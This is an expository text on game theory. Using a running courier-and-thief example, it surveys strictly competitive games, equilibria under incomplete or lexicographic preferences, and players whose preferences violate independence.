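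The game is zero-sum only if the players' preferences over lotteries are also opposed. Game theorists call such a game strictly competitive, and textbooks have long treated these games as zero-sum games with utilities measured on different scales. Khan, Pedersen and Schrittesser, in *Two-Person Adversarial Games are Zero-Sum* (2024), trace the idea to Luce and Raiffa in 1957 and find it stated explicitly in a 1987 survey by Robert Aumann. Neither gave a proof. Adler, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, in *A Note on Strictly Competitive Games* (2009), gave two proofs for games with finitely many strategies.

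One of their proofs uses only averages. Both players' utilities are scaled from 0 to 1, and the thief's are written as losses, meaning 1 minus his utility. The game is zero-sum after rescaling if the courier's table of utilities matches the thief's table of losses. Opposed preferences ensure that the tables agree at her best and worst cells. Suppose they disagree somewhere, and pick the cell where they differ most. By gradually moving probability from her worst cell to her best, the players can reach a mixed profile that she finds as good as the chosen cell. He must also find the two equally good, because their preferences are opposed. The average difference between the tables at that profile therefore equals the difference in the chosen cell, which is the largest. But the profile gives some probability to her best cell, where the difference is zero, so the average must be smaller than the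 largest difference. This contradiction shows that the tables agree everywhere.

An older definition of strictly competitive games, which the courier game meets, requires opposition only over pure strategies. Adler and colleagues dismiss that definition as "of no interest", which seems too quick, since opposite rankings were enough to show that the thief favours the bridge. If the players are opposed over all mixed profiles, the thief's utility and the courier's utility with its sign reversed represent the same ranking of those profiles. A representation that is linear in each player's mix is unique except for its zero and unit, so one must be a rescaling of the other. Khan and colleagues credit Raimondo with a 2023 proof of this result for games in which each player picks a number from an interval and the utilities are continuous, and then prove a version that covers both cases. Raimondo's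 *Strictly competitive games* (2025) covers finite, countable and uncountable sets of strategies.

An analyst who can establish that the two players rank lotteries in opposite order needs to interview only the courier. The thief's utilities are then a = 1 − r and b = 1 − l. The formula for p becomes l/(1 + l − r), so the courier's equilibrium mix is also the one that guarantees her average.

Even without that opposition, the courier game has the same equilibrium as some zero-sum game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) defines a wider class of games that become zero-sum once we also add amounts that depend on the other player's action. Here, we multiply the courier's utilities by 13 and the thief's by 15. We then subtract 11.4 from the courier's when the thief is on the bridge and 13 when he is in the tunnel, and subtract 2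 from the thief's when the courier is in the tunnel. The thief's numbers for R, E, L and H become 7.5, 0, 1 and 13, and the courier's are the same with minus signs. The equilibrium is still 8/13 and 2/3. However, the new numbers no longer show the bargain that both players preferred, so we can use the zero-sum version to find the equilibrium but not to judge whether the players have anything to negotiate.

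### Testing and reporting the answer

Once the analyst has a solution, the easiest way to test it is to ask the courier about the routes themselves, for example which one she would take if the thief were on the bridge 70 per cent of the time. Her raw answers of 0.8 and 0.3 imply that she switches to the tunnel at q = 0.67, so she would take the tunnel. The corrected values of 0.51 and 0.19 imply that she switches at 0.76, so she would take the bridge. Her reply shows which pair predicts her choice better. Several such questions would locate her switching point, which is the only thing the solution needs from her. Both routes are gambles, so these questions avoid the problems that sure outcomes cause. The analyst can ask the thief about his two hiding places in the same way.

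It also helps to know how much of the answer would hold if the numbers were different. The rankings alone show that both players randomise and that the thief is on the bridge more than half the time.

Suppose each utility could lie anywhere between its raw and its corrected value. Then q is between 0.62 and 0.83, p is between 0.62 and 0.75, and the parcel arrives between 34 and 47 per cent of the time. Most parcels therefore fail to arrive, whichever values in the range are right. Since q is above 1/2, the parcel arrives less than half the time exactly when p is also above 1/2, which happens exactly when a + b is less than 1. In the range, a + b is at most 0.7, so the thief would have to value robberies and late deliveries a good deal more, relative to a beating, before most parcels arrived.

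The figure of 46 per cent depends on the four numbers 0.8, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. The corrected numbers give 37 per cent. An insurer who uses either figure to set premiums should know which answers it came from.

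## When a player cannot compare every pair of lotteries

Suppose an analyst asks the courier which route she would take if the thief were on the bridge 70 per cent of the time, and she can't answer because she doesn't know how to weigh a better chance of delivery against the risk of a beating. She isn't indifferent between the routes, since a slightly higher chance of the thief being on the bridge wouldn't decide it for her.

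The expected utility theorem assumes completeness, which means that a player can compare every pair of lotteries. In *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1962) called this perhaps the most questionable of the axioms. He thought several of them describe real people badly, but he found completeness hard to accept even as a standard for rational people. Completeness is also doubtful for groups. If a company's owners favour one plan and its managers another, the company may have no preference until someone settles the dispute.

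In 1944, von Neumann and Morgenstern acknowledged that a theory without completeness was possible. They wrote that it would lead to a "many-dimensional vector concept of utility", which they found more complicated and less satisfactory, and did not develop. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok developed such a theory in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom* (2004).

### One utility function or a set of them

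Aumann's own approach was to look for a single utility function that respects whatever preferences the player does have. If she prefers one lottery to another, it must have the higher average, and if she finds them equally good, the averages must be equal. A player who picks the lottery with the highest average will then never pick one when she prefers another that is available. (In a correction two years later, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, and that it holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences or if the continuity assumption is stronger.)

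A single function also ranks pairs of lotteries that the player has no view on, so someone who sees only the function can't tell which comparisons are hers.

Dubra and colleagues use a set of utility functions instead of a single one. One lottery is at least as good as another exactly when its average utility is at least as high under every function in the set. It is better if its average is also strictly higher under some function. If two functions rank the lotteries in opposite orders, the player cannot compare them.

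Suppose the courier can't choose between her raw and her corrected answers from the standard gamble. Her switching point is 67 per cent with the raw answers and 76 per cent with the corrected ones. She therefore prefers the bridge if the thief is on it less than 67 per cent of the time, prefers the tunnel if he is on the bridge more than 76 per cent of the time, and is undecided in between.

Dubra and colleagues prove that preferences have this form if they are transitive and satisfy independence and continuity. Continuity here means that if each lottery in one sequence is at least as good as the matching lottery in another, and both sequences converge, then the limit of the first is at least as good as the limit of the second (as stated in a working version of the paper, under the pen name Manolo, 2002).

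With finitely many outcomes, this has a geometric explanation. Independence implies that only the changes in the chances matter. If shifting a 10 per cent chance from a robbery to a late delivery improves one lottery, it improves every lottery in which that shift is possible. By transitivity, two improvements in a row are also an improvement. The directions of improvement therefore form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is the set of directions that satisfy some collection of linear inequalities. Each inequality has one number for each outcome, and a change satisfies it if the average of these numbers, weighted by the chances, does not fall. These numbers are one of the utility functions in the set.

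Under expected utility, the set contains a single function, which is a single point in the earlier plot of the courier's possible utilities. Under stochastic dominance, it contains every function consistent with the ranking, which is the whole triangle. The second-degree dominance that Perea and colleagues use corresponds to a smaller region inside the triangle.

The courier's two assessments can be pictured as two points. Adding the points on the line between them would not change how the courier compares lotteries, because whenever two functions agree about a pair of lotteries, so does any weighted sum of them. The set of functions is therefore unique only up to adding such weighted sums, including limits, and changing the zero and unit.

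### Payoffs with several components

Sometimes the set of functions is part of the description of the game. Gerasimou (2018), in *Dominance-solvable multicriteria games with incomplete preferences*, borrows from earlier work the example of a firm that competes for both profit and market share. Shapley (1956), in *Equilibrium Points in Games with Vector Payoffs*, had in mind payoffs of ships, men and money whose relative values nobody knows. The published version, Shapley and Rigby (1959), includes a note by Fred Rigby, who had met the problem while analysing a combat situation in which it mattered both to move one's own forces and to stop the enemy from moving theirs.

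Each player's payoff is then a list of numbers, called a vector, with one component for each utility function. One vector is better than another if it is at least as high in every component and higher in at least one.

Shapley assumes that players "respond linearly" to mixtures, meaning that a coin toss between two vectors is worth as much as the vector halfway between them. This is harmless if the components are already utilities, such as one for each group of shareholders. But if the components are numbers of ships, it is an extra assumption about risk, just as it is for sums of money.

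Under that assumption, Shapley shows how to find every mixed equilibrium. We give each player a positive weight for each component, add up the weighted components, and solve the resulting game with single-number payoffs. Every equilibrium of a game produced in this way is an equilibrium of the vector game, and varying the weights produces all of them. (If we allow some weights to be zero, we get the larger set of "weak" equilibria, in which no player can improve every component at once.)

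For one half of the proof, a player who maximises the weighted sum cannot switch to a better vector, because that would raise the sum. The other half uses the fact about flat-sided solids that linked dominance equilibria to utilities in the courier game. That link is a special case of Shapley's theorem, in which a player's components are the chance of the best outcome, the chance of one of the best two, and so on.

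The two players may weight ships, men and money differently, so the weighted game need not be zero-sum, even if one side's loss of each is always the other's gain. If we give both players the same weights, the weighted game is zero-sum and has a solution, so at least one equilibrium always exists.

### Equilibria as the union over all completions

Bade (2005), in *Nash equilibrium in games with incomplete preferences*, proves that the equilibria of a game with incomplete preferences are exactly the profiles that are equilibria of at least one completion of the game. A completion replaces each player's preferences with a complete ranking that preserves all of that player's existing strict preferences and indifferences. The theorem does not depend on vectors or lotteries.

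The easy direction is that every equilibrium of a completion is also an equilibrium of the original game. If one were not, some player could switch strategy and reach an outcome that he or she prefers in the original game. The completion keeps that preference, so the player would gain from the same switch there, and the profile would not be an equilibrium of the completion.

For the converse, we start with an equilibrium of the original game and build a completion in which it remains an equilibrium. For each player, we rank the equilibrium outcome above every outcome that the player couldn't compare with it. This can't create a cycle, because a cycle would require the player to have already ranked one of those outcomes at least as high as the equilibrium outcome, and the player couldn't compare them. We then rank the remaining incomparable pairs in any consistent way. No player can reach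 a better outcome by switching, so the profile is an equilibrium of this completion.

In the courier game, even partial comparisons of lotteries greatly narrow the set of mixed equilibria. Suppose the courier can't choose between her two assessments, and the thief can't choose between his raw and his corrected utilities. The mixed equilibria are then the pairs with p between about 0.62 and 0.75 and q between about 0.67 and 0.76. This rectangle covers about 1 per cent of the square of possible pairs, compared with half when we know only the rankings. Throughout the rectangle, the parcel arrives between 37 and 46 per cent of the time, so its chance of arriving is fairly predictable even though neither player can compare every pair of lotteries.

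### A pure equilibrium that a coin toss removes

Bade allows any complete ranking as a completion, while Shapley uses only weighted sums. Weighted sums are enough for mixed strategies in a finite game. *Nash Equilibria with Incomplete Preferences* (Cerboni Baiardi, Caprari and Molho, 2025) gives an example showing that they are not enough for pure strategies. With the opponent's strategy fixed, a player can get (4, 4), (3, 6) or (6, 3), where the two numbers could be a firm's scores for profit and market share.

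Neither alternative beats (4, 4), since each is worse in one component. The opponent has no reason to switch either, so the profile that gives (4, 4) is a pure equilibrium. But if the firm tosses a coin between the other two options, it averages (4.5, 4.5), which is better in both components. The profile is therefore no longer an equilibrium once the firm can randomise.

When payoffs are single numbers, a pure equilibrium always remains an equilibrium after we allow mixed strategies. The average of several numbers is never higher than the highest of them, so if no pure alternative beats a strategy, no mix of those alternatives does either.

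No weights can rescue (4, 4). Let λ be the weight on the first component and 1 − λ the weight on the second. The option (4, 4) always scores 4. It does at least as well as the other two only if

4 ≥ 3λ + 6(1 − λ), which gives λ ≥ 2/3, and

4 ≥ 6λ + 3(1 − λ), which gives λ ≤ 1/3.

No λ satisfies both. Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues show more generally that, in finite games, the pure equilibria that no weights produce are exactly those that stop being equilibria when players may randomise.

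They also give a more concrete example, in which two firms choose how much to produce and care about both profit and revenue. If the first firm produces its medium quantity, the second has these options.

| Second firm's output | Profit | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 4.18 | 6.0 |
| Medium | 2.76 | 6.4 |
| High | 2.04 | 7.5 |

Medium output is an equilibrium choice because each alternative lowers either profit or revenue. Yet no weighting of profit and revenue favours medium over both low and high output, because the firm would have to give revenue at least 3.55 times the weight of profit to favour it over low, and at most about 0.65 times to favour it over high. A coin toss between low and high output averages a profit of 3.11 and a revenue of 6.75, both higher than medium output yields.

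Economists commonly model such firms as maximising a weighted sum of profit and revenue. An economist who does this will therefore never predict medium output.

### Does the coin toss really beat the middle option?

The firm that tosses a coin gets either (3, 6) or (6, 3), never the average of (4.5, 4.5). Whether the toss is better than a certain (4, 4) depends on whether the firm's preferences follow these averages. If the scores only rank the levels of profit and market share, we could write 5 instead of 4 for the middle level of each without changing the order. The middle option would then be (5, 5), which beats the coin toss's average. So the example assumes that each component is a cardinal utility, though it assumes nothing about how to trade one component off against the other.

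Cerboni Baiardi and colleagues keep (4, 4) by giving up weighted sums. One of their value functions compares each option with a reference point and counts only the component that does worst relative to that point. If the reference point is (4, 4), then (4, 4) scores 0, while (3, 6) and (6, 3) both score −1 because each has one component that is 1 below the reference. In the two-firm example, a firm with this value function attends to profit when its costs are above a reference level and to revenue when they are below it.

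This suits a firm that must meet a target on each criterion, such as a loan condition on profit and a minimum market share. The firm would be certain to miss one target if it tossed a coin, so it has good reason not to treat the toss as a 4.5 on each criterion.

The method's weakness is that its results depend heavily on the reference point. To recover (4, 4) as an equilibrium, the analyst sets the reference point at (4, 4). That is fine for listing all the equilibria, which is what the method is for, but it doesn't predict which one the players will reach. An analyst who wants a prediction needs independent evidence of the targets. A game may also have no pure equilibrium to recover, as in the courier game.

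Evren takes the opposite view in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations* (Evren, 2012). An academic called Klaus must book a restaurant for a guest without knowing whether the guest prefers meat or vegetarian food. One restaurant specialises in each, and a third serves both, but badly. If the guest likes meat, the meat restaurant is worth 1, the vegetarian one 0 and the third, say, 0.3. If the guest is vegetarian, the first two numbers swap. Klaus can't rank any two of the restaurants, but tossing a coin between the specialists gives an average of 0.5 whichever taste the guest has, so he has a reason never to book the third.

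Evren calls a pure equilibrium "randomization-proof" if no mixed strategy gives any player something better, given what the others do. If each player's set of utility functions is convex (it contains every weighted average of its members) and meets some technical conditions, these are exactly the pure equilibria we find by choosing one utility function from each player's set. In the example with three vectors, (3, 6) and (6, 3) are randomization-proof, but (4, 4) is not.

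The technical conditions have drawbacks. If a set of functions includes its limits, as it may in the theorem of Dubra and colleagues, some functions in it can rank two lotteries equally even though the player prefers one. For a courier who relies on stochastic dominance, one such limit gives late delivery and robbery the same utility. Maximising it could lead her to accept a robbery when she could have had a late delivery. Evren avoids this by counting one lottery as better only if every function gives it a strictly higher average. But then a tie under a single function leaves her undecided, even if all the other functions give the same lottery a higher average. Evren accepts this so that he can work with one function at a time.

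Evren's test is right for Klaus, because the numbers are utilities and he can toss a coin, but wrong for a firm with two targets. The same vectors can describe either situation, so an analyst has to find out what the numbers measure before deciding whether (4, 4) is an equilibrium.

### Living with many equilibria

Allowing incomplete preferences usually produces many equilibria, a multiplicity Gerasimou calls "often severe". Gerasimou, following Bade, notes that preferences may be incomplete because the players can't resolve the trade-offs, or because the modeller doesn't know how they resolve them. As with the dominance equilibria of the courier game, a large set of equilibria is easier to defend when only the modeller lacks the information.

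Players who are themselves undecided face further problems. *A set optimization approach to zero-sum matrix games with multi-dimensional payoffs* (2017) points out two properties of ordinary zero-sum equilibria that Shapley's lack. First, players in an ordinary zero-sum game can each pick a strategy from a different equilibrium and still be in equilibrium together. A counterexample later showed that this does not carry over to vector payoffs, as Aumann had believed it did. Second, an ordinary equilibrium strategy guarantees a player the value of the game, while an equilibrium strategy in a vector game may give no particular guarantee. The paper instead proposes that each player compare strategies by the whole set of average payoffs that the opponent could impose, and choose one whose set no other strategy improves on.

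Gerasimou narrows the set by repeatedly removing a strategy when another is at least as good against everything the opponents might do and better against something. If this leaves each player with only strategies they cannot rank against one another, every remaining profile is an equilibrium of the original game. A less strict version also removes a strategy when the player sometimes cannot compare it with the other, as long as the other is never worse and sometimes better. That version can eliminate every equilibrium and leave a profile from which a player would gain by switching.

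An analyst can also ask the players for a little more information. Rigby admitted that finding all the equilibria of a vector game could be extremely tedious, but thought it worthwhile because it limits the range over which anyone needs to compare the weights. Kokkala and colleagues suggest recording partial information as a set of possible weights. If the firm can say only that profit matters at least as much as market share, λ is at least 1/2. Then (6, 3) scores at least 4.5, while (4, 4) scores 4 and (3, 6) scores at most 4.5. The firm should choose (6, 3), and it doesn't need to know the exact value of λ to do so.

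Kokkala and colleagues use these weights only to compare definite outcomes. They argue that if a player's preferences over outcomes are incomplete, we can't reasonably assume any preferences over lotteries. That seems too strong, because Inga, who can't rank good coffee against a quiet room, can still prefer a 60 per cent chance of both to a 50 per cent chance, if she otherwise gets neither. But their caution is justified for the coin toss between (3, 6) and (6, 3). A firm that can't say how much market share a unit of profit is worth may also be unable to say whether it prefers the toss to a certain (4, 4).

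## When continuity or independence fails

Even if every player can compare every pair of lotteries, a game may have no equilibrium in mixed strategies. Nash's theorem also relies on continuity and independence, which expected-utility preferences satisfy. Continuity prevents a player from treating one outcome as infinitely more important than another, and independence makes her willing to mix between options she finds equally good.

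### Putting one consideration before all others

In a lexicographic comparison, a player looks at one consideration first and uses the next only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989), in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*, give the example of an investor who first minimises the chance of ruin and then, among gambles with the same chance of ruin, maximises average wealth. For this investor, no increase in average wealth can make up for even a tiny extra chance of ruin.

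This investor violates continuity but can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence. In 1954 Melvin Hausner showed that if we drop continuity and keep the other axioms, each outcome has a list of utilities instead of one. The player compares lotteries by the average of the first utilities, then by the average of the second if those tie, and so on.

With n outcomes, a list never needs more than n − 1 utilities. Blume and colleagues sketch a geometric reason. Independence again lets us look only at changes in the chances. A flat boundary separates changes for the better from changes for the worse, but some changes lie on the boundary itself. A second boundary sorts those, and a third sorts any that lie on the second. The chances of n outcomes have only n − 1 dimensions, and each step removes one, so there are at most n − 1 steps.

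In *On the Foundations of Game Theory*, Fishburn uses a game in which each player has only two strategies to refute the view that such utilities are "perfectly satisfactory for game theory". The phrase comes from Robert Thrall, who wrote an exposition of Hausner's theory. Aumann repeated the view in his 1962 paper on incomplete preferences, as did Luce and Raiffa in their textbook, and Fishburn admits that he had believed it too.

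### A courier game without an equilibrium

Fishburn's game is zero-sum, and its payoffs are pairs of numbers. The courier game has the same structure if the thief cares first about the chance of a beating and then about the chance of a robbery, and if the courier has exactly the opposite preferences. The thief's payoffs are then as follows.

| | Thief waits on the bridge | Thief waits in the tunnel |
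|---|---|---|
| **Courier takes the bridge** | R: (0, 1) | E: (0, 0) |
| **Courier takes the tunnel** | L: (0, 0) | H: (1, 0) |

With p and q as the players' chances of being on the bridge, his average payoff is ((1 − p)(1 − q), pq). He wants this to be as high as possible and she wants it to be as low as possible. (They could also care about early and late delivery, but the first two considerations always settle the choice.)

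If there is any chance that the thief is in the tunnel, the courier takes the bridge for certain. If the thief is certain to be on the bridge, the tunnel carries no risk of a beating, so she takes it to avoid a robbery. The thief waits in the tunnel if there is any chance that she will come through it. Otherwise, he waits on the bridge.

Suppose there were an equilibrium. If q were below 1, she would always take the bridge, so he would always wait there, and q would be 1. If q were 1, she would always take the tunnel, so he would always wait there, and q would be 0. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so there is no equilibrium.

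An equilibrium exists again if the thief accepts any finite trade-off between beatings and robberies. If a beating is worth 1 to the thief and a robbery is worth ε, the equilibrium is p = q = 1/(1 + ε). With ε at 0.01, both are on the bridge about 99 per cent of the time, and the 1 per cent chance that he is in the tunnel is just enough to make her indifferent. As ε shrinks, p and q both approach 1, but if they reached 1, she would switch to the tunnel.

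*Distribution-Valued Games* (Bürgin, 2020) identifies the step of Nash's proof that breaks down. The proof requires that if a strategy is a best reply to each of a sequence of opposing strategies, it is also a best reply to their limit. This fails for the courier, whose best reply is the bridge when q is 0.9, 0.99, 0.999 and so on, but the tunnel when q = 1.

The thief's guaranteed payoff has a similar jump. For any q below 1, his worst case is that the courier takes the bridge, which leaves him with (0, q). He can therefore improve his guarantee by raising q towards 1, but at q = 1 she takes the tunnel and he gets (0, 0). Since every q below 1 can be improved on and q = 1 guarantees only (0, 0), he has no maximin strategy. The courier can limit his payoff as far as possible by always taking the bridge. If she does, though, he waits there, and she would then rather take the tunnel.

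### What survives of the zero-sum theory

Fishburn proves that if a lexicographic zero-sum game has an equilibrium, each player's strategy in it gives the best possible guarantee. Players can also pick strategies from different equilibria and still be in equilibrium, which is not generally true when preferences are incomplete. But a lexicographic game may have no equilibrium, and in some games neither player has a best guarantee.

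Even when both players have a best guarantee, the strategies that secure them may not form an equilibrium. Fishburn's example amounts to matching pennies with a tie-breaker. The player who wants to match cares first about winning and then about showing heads, and the opponent has the opposite preferences. Tossing a fair coin gives each player the best guarantee. But against a coin toss, the matching player wins half the time whatever he shows, so he shows heads for certain. The opponent then shows tails, the matching player switches to tails, the opponent switches to heads, and the cycle repeats.

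Fishburn concluded that game theory without continuity is "rather barren". This matters even if nobody really has infinitely strong priorities, since a modeller may adopt strict priorities simply because they are easy to state. Most people who say they would never accept any extra risk of injury still cross the road, but in a common model in artificial intelligence, an agent puts its assigned goal first and considers costs only afterwards. Turrini (2018), in *Endogenous games with goals*, notes that games with such preferences may lack equilibria. He instead gives each agent a finite bonus for reaching its goal, large enough that any outcome that meets the goal is better than any that doesn't. The bonus also determines how much risk of missing the goal the agent will accept to save costs, whereas under strict priority it would accept none.

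### Whole distributions as payoffs

The belief that lexicographic games have equilibria reappeared decades after Fishburn's paper. In *On Game-Theoretic Risk Management (Part One)* (2015), Stefan Rass proposed games in which each payoff is a probability distribution of losses. For example, an attack on a water supply could cause anything from a brief interruption to a disaster, a range that a single number would not show.

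Players compare two distributions by their tails, meaning the chances of the largest losses. Rass defines this comparison using moments, which are the averages of the loss, its square, its cube and so on. One distribution is worse than another if its moments are higher from some power onwards. Large losses dominate the higher moments, so when there are finitely many possible losses, all at least 1, the rule is lexicographic and compares the chance of the largest loss first, then of the next largest, and so on.

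Bürgin's thesis and *Remarks on the tail order on moment sequences* (2021) found two errors in this theory. One is the claim that the comparison is always complete. Jeremias Epperlein constructed two distributions whose moments overtake each other endlessly, because each in turn places some probability a little closer to the maximum loss. This is unlikely to matter in practice, and an analyst can avoid it by sorting losses into a finite number of categories. *On Game Theory Using Stochastic Tail Orders* (Rass, König and colleagues, 2021), a correction written jointly with the critics, also shows that the comparison is complete for continuous distributions whose densities consist of finitely many polynomial pieces.

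The more serious error was claiming that these games always have mixed equilibria. In the critics' counterexample, each cell gives the chances of a small, a medium and a large loss. We can think of the row player as an attacker who wants large losses and the column player as a defender who wants small ones.

| | Defence 1 | Defence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack 1** | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
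| **Attack 2** | 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5 |

If only the chance of a large loss mattered, the only equilibrium would be for each player to toss a coin, and a large loss would occur 30 per cent of the time. Against a defender who tosses a coin, both attacks give the same chance of a large loss, but attack 1 gives a 25 per cent chance of a medium loss and attack 2 only 15 per cent, so the attacker always uses attack 1. The defender then switches to defence 2, and so on. No other pair of strategies is an equilibrium either, because one of the players could always change the chance of a large loss in their own favour.

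Such failures are typical of lexicographic games without a pure equilibrium. Bürgin proves that if we draw all the components of the payoffs at random from a continuous distribution, the probability of a properly mixed equilibrium is zero. A mixed equilibrium for the most important component is an equilibrium of the whole game only if the less important components also give the players no reason to deviate, which would be a coincidence. The chance that a random zero-sum game has any equilibrium is therefore the chance that it has a pure one. We found this to be two in three when each player has two strategies, 30 per cent with three and about 4 per cent with five.

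An analyst might not notice the problem, because the software can still return an answer. In fictitious play, a method of solving games, each player repeatedly chooses a best reply to the other's past choices. Rass and colleagues found that if the program treats payoffs within a small rounding error as equal, fictitious play can settle on strategies that are not an equilibrium. An analyst can easily check such an answer by comparing it with each pure strategy, on the less important considerations as well as the most important one. In the example, this check would immediately show that attack 1 is better than the coin toss.

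Rass and colleagues propose a "lexicographic Nash equilibrium" instead. In such an equilibrium, a player can gain on a less important consideration by changing strategy only if the opponent can respond in a way that makes the player worse off on a more important one. In the example, both players tossing a coin qualifies because, although the attacker can raise the chance of a medium loss by always using attack 1, the defender can then cut the chance of a large loss from 30 to 10 per cent by choosing defence 2.

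To find such strategies, their software first computes the best guarantee for the most important consideration. It then optimises the next consideration while keeping that guarantee, and continues down the list. The argument for stopping there is reasonable if the players meet repeatedly and the defender can observe what the attacker does. In a single encounter, the defender can't respond in time, so the attacker still has a reason to use attack 1.

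Bürgin gives up strict priority instead. He divides the range of losses into segments and treats the average loss in each segment as a separate objective. Equilibria then exist by Shapley's theorem on vector payoffs, but they depend on how we weight the objectives. We therefore have to decide how much a disaster matters compared with a series of minor losses, which the tail comparison did not require.

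### People who dislike mixing

Independence can fail even when preferences are complete and continuous. The standard example is a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais described in 1953. Many people prefer $1 million for certain to a gamble with an 89 per cent chance of $1 million, a 10 per cent chance of $5 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. But they also prefer a 10 per cent chance of $5 million to an 11 per cent chance of $1 million. Both options in the first choice include an 89 per cent chance of $1 million. If we replace that chance in both with an 89 per cent chance of nothing, we get the second choice. Independence implies that this replacement shouldn't change which option is better.

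A small change to expected utility can produce this pattern. Suppose a player uses the staircase formula for average utility but multiplies each step by the square of the chance of climbing it, instead of by the chance itself. If winning nothing is worth 0, $1 million is worth 1 and $5 million is worth 1.5, the certain million scores 1 and the first gamble scores 0.985. In the second choice, the 11 per cent chance of $1 million scores 0.0121 and the 10 per cent chance of $5 million scores 0.015. The player therefore makes both choices that Allais described.

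Suppose the courier evaluates lotteries this way, with values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 for E, L, R and H. If the thief is on the bridge three days in four, both routes score 2.125. If she tosses a coin between them, she has a 7/8 chance of getting R or better, a 1/2 chance of L or better, and a 1/8 chance of E. The coin toss therefore scores 1 + 49/64 + 1/4 + 1/64, or about 2.03. She finds the routes equally good but prefers either one to tossing a coin between them.

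The same is true of any mix of two different lotteries. Mixing averages the chances of climbing each step, and the square of an average is smaller than the average of the squares. A mix therefore scores less than the better of the two routes, however likely the thief is to be on each. The courier will always choose one route for certain, but the game has no equilibrium in which she does, so it has no equilibrium at all.

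Experiments suggest that such preferences are common. Crawford (1990), in *Equilibrium without Independence*, reports an experiment by Coombs and Huang in which people ranked two lotteries and a mix of them. 45 per cent of the rankings were inconsistent with expected utility. Of those inconsistent rankings, 59 per cent fitted a liking for mixing and 41 per cent a dislike of it. Later experiments found a roughly even split between the two.

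Someone can also appear to dislike mixing because the model leaves out a decision. Suppose the courier needs a torch for the tunnel and a raincoat for the bridge, has room for only one, and must pack before she tosses the coin. She will sometimes have the wrong one, so a definite route is better. Crawford credits David Kreps and Evan Porteus with the general point that having to make another decision before uncertainty resolves can make an expected utility maximiser seem averse to mixing. In this case, the analyst can include packing in the courier's strategies, so that she tosses the coin first and packs for whichever route it selects.

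### Equilibrium in beliefs

Crawford's solution is to change what the probabilities in an equilibrium describe. In Nash's definition, the number p is both the courier's plan to randomise and the thief's expectation about her. In an equilibrium in beliefs, it need only be the thief's expectation. Each player's belief may give positive probability only to strategies that are best for the other player, but nobody has to randomise.

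In the example, the courier thinks the thief is on the bridge with probability 3/4, so both routes are best for her and she picks one. If the thief compares averages and values his outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1, he is also indifferent when he believes she is equally likely to take either route. These beliefs are therefore an equilibrium, even though she would never toss a coin.

Crawford proves that equilibria in beliefs exist in finite games whenever preferences are complete, transitive and continuous. These equilibria coincide with Nash equilibria if no player dislikes mixing. Volij (1996), in *Epistemic Conditions for Equilibrium in Beliefs without Independence*, extends an earlier result to many such preferences. The result describes what players must know about each other for their beliefs to form an equilibrium.

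The idea also answers a common objection to mixed strategies, that business people don't toss coins. But it makes the probabilities harder to use. A thief who faces a different courier each day may be right to expect half of them to take the bridge. If he faces the same one every day and she always takes the bridge, he will soon stop believing the chance is a half. An insurer can therefore treat p as a frequency only if it has some further reason to think that couriers' choices vary.

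### After the coin has landed

Equilibria still exist when a player likes mixing, but she may not want to carry out the plan. Suppose the courier finds the two routes equally good and a coin toss between them better than either. If the toss selects the tunnel and her preferences haven't changed, she would rather toss again than go. If she instead slightly prefers the bridge, she may never take the tunnel, even though the chance of taking it was partly what made the toss attractive.

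Dekel, Safra and Segal (1991), in *Existence and Dynamic Consistency of Nash Equilibrium with Non-expected Utility Preferences*, describe several solutions. Mark Machina argued that preferences after the toss should take into account the risk the player has already borne. On this view, the courier follows the coin because she has already had her chance at the bridge. Other approaches restrict which preferences or strategies a player can have. Perea (2025), in *Dynamic consistency in games without expected utility*, looks for basic conditions under which players keep to their plans in games with several moves.

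Dekel and colleagues also study players who don't multiply probabilities together. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had suspected that the rule for combining chances was the critical part of their theory. In place of that rule, Dekel and colleagues assume a player evaluates a lottery over lotteries from the inside out, replacing each inner lottery with a certain amount that she finds just as good. The result depends on which event she thinks of as coming first.

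The courier who squares her chances faces a thief who is on the bridge three days in four. If she thinks of her coin as landing before the thief's location is settled, each side of the coin gives her a lottery worth 2.125. The toss is therefore also worth 2.125, and she is happy to toss the coin and follow the result. Dekel and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium if both players think this way.

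If she thinks of the thief's location as settled first, the coin gives her R or L when he is on the bridge, which is worth 2.25, and E or H when he is in the tunnel, which is worth 1.75. Combining these with chances of 3/4 and 1/4 gives 1.75 + 0.5 × 9/16, or about 2.03. She would now rather choose a route herself than toss the coin. A thief who values his outcomes at 4, 3, 2 and 1 is indifferent only if she takes each route half the time, but an even mix is never her best reply, wherever he is likely to be. So this version of the game has no equilibrium. Dekel and colleagues show that when players think of themselves as moving second, they must maximise expected utility for the sets of best replies to have the form that Nash's proof needs in every game.

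When the routes seem equally good to the courier, an analyst can test for both problems by asking whether she would pay a small fee to choose a route instead of tossing a coin, and whether, if she had already tossed it, she would want to toss it again. If she answers yes to either, the analyst shouldn't assume she will carry out an equilibrium mix.

### Prospect theory in games

Prospect theory, which we used earlier to correct measured utilities, also violates independence. Metzger and Rieger (2018), in *Non-cooperative games with prospect theory players and dominated strategies*, apply it to games. They assume that each player distorts the probabilities of her opponents' choices but not of her own, so she is always willing to mix between equally good strategies. They prove that an equilibrium exists if the reference point, which separates gains from losses, is fixed or changes continuously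 with the players' strategies.

If the reference point can jump, a player may have no best choice even without an opponent. Suppose someone can choose any lottery between £1 and £2, and her reference point is £1 if there is any chance of getting £1, and £2 otherwise. She wants a tiny chance of getting £1, so that £2 will feel like a gain. The smaller the chance the better, but if it is zero, £2 no longer feels like a gain.

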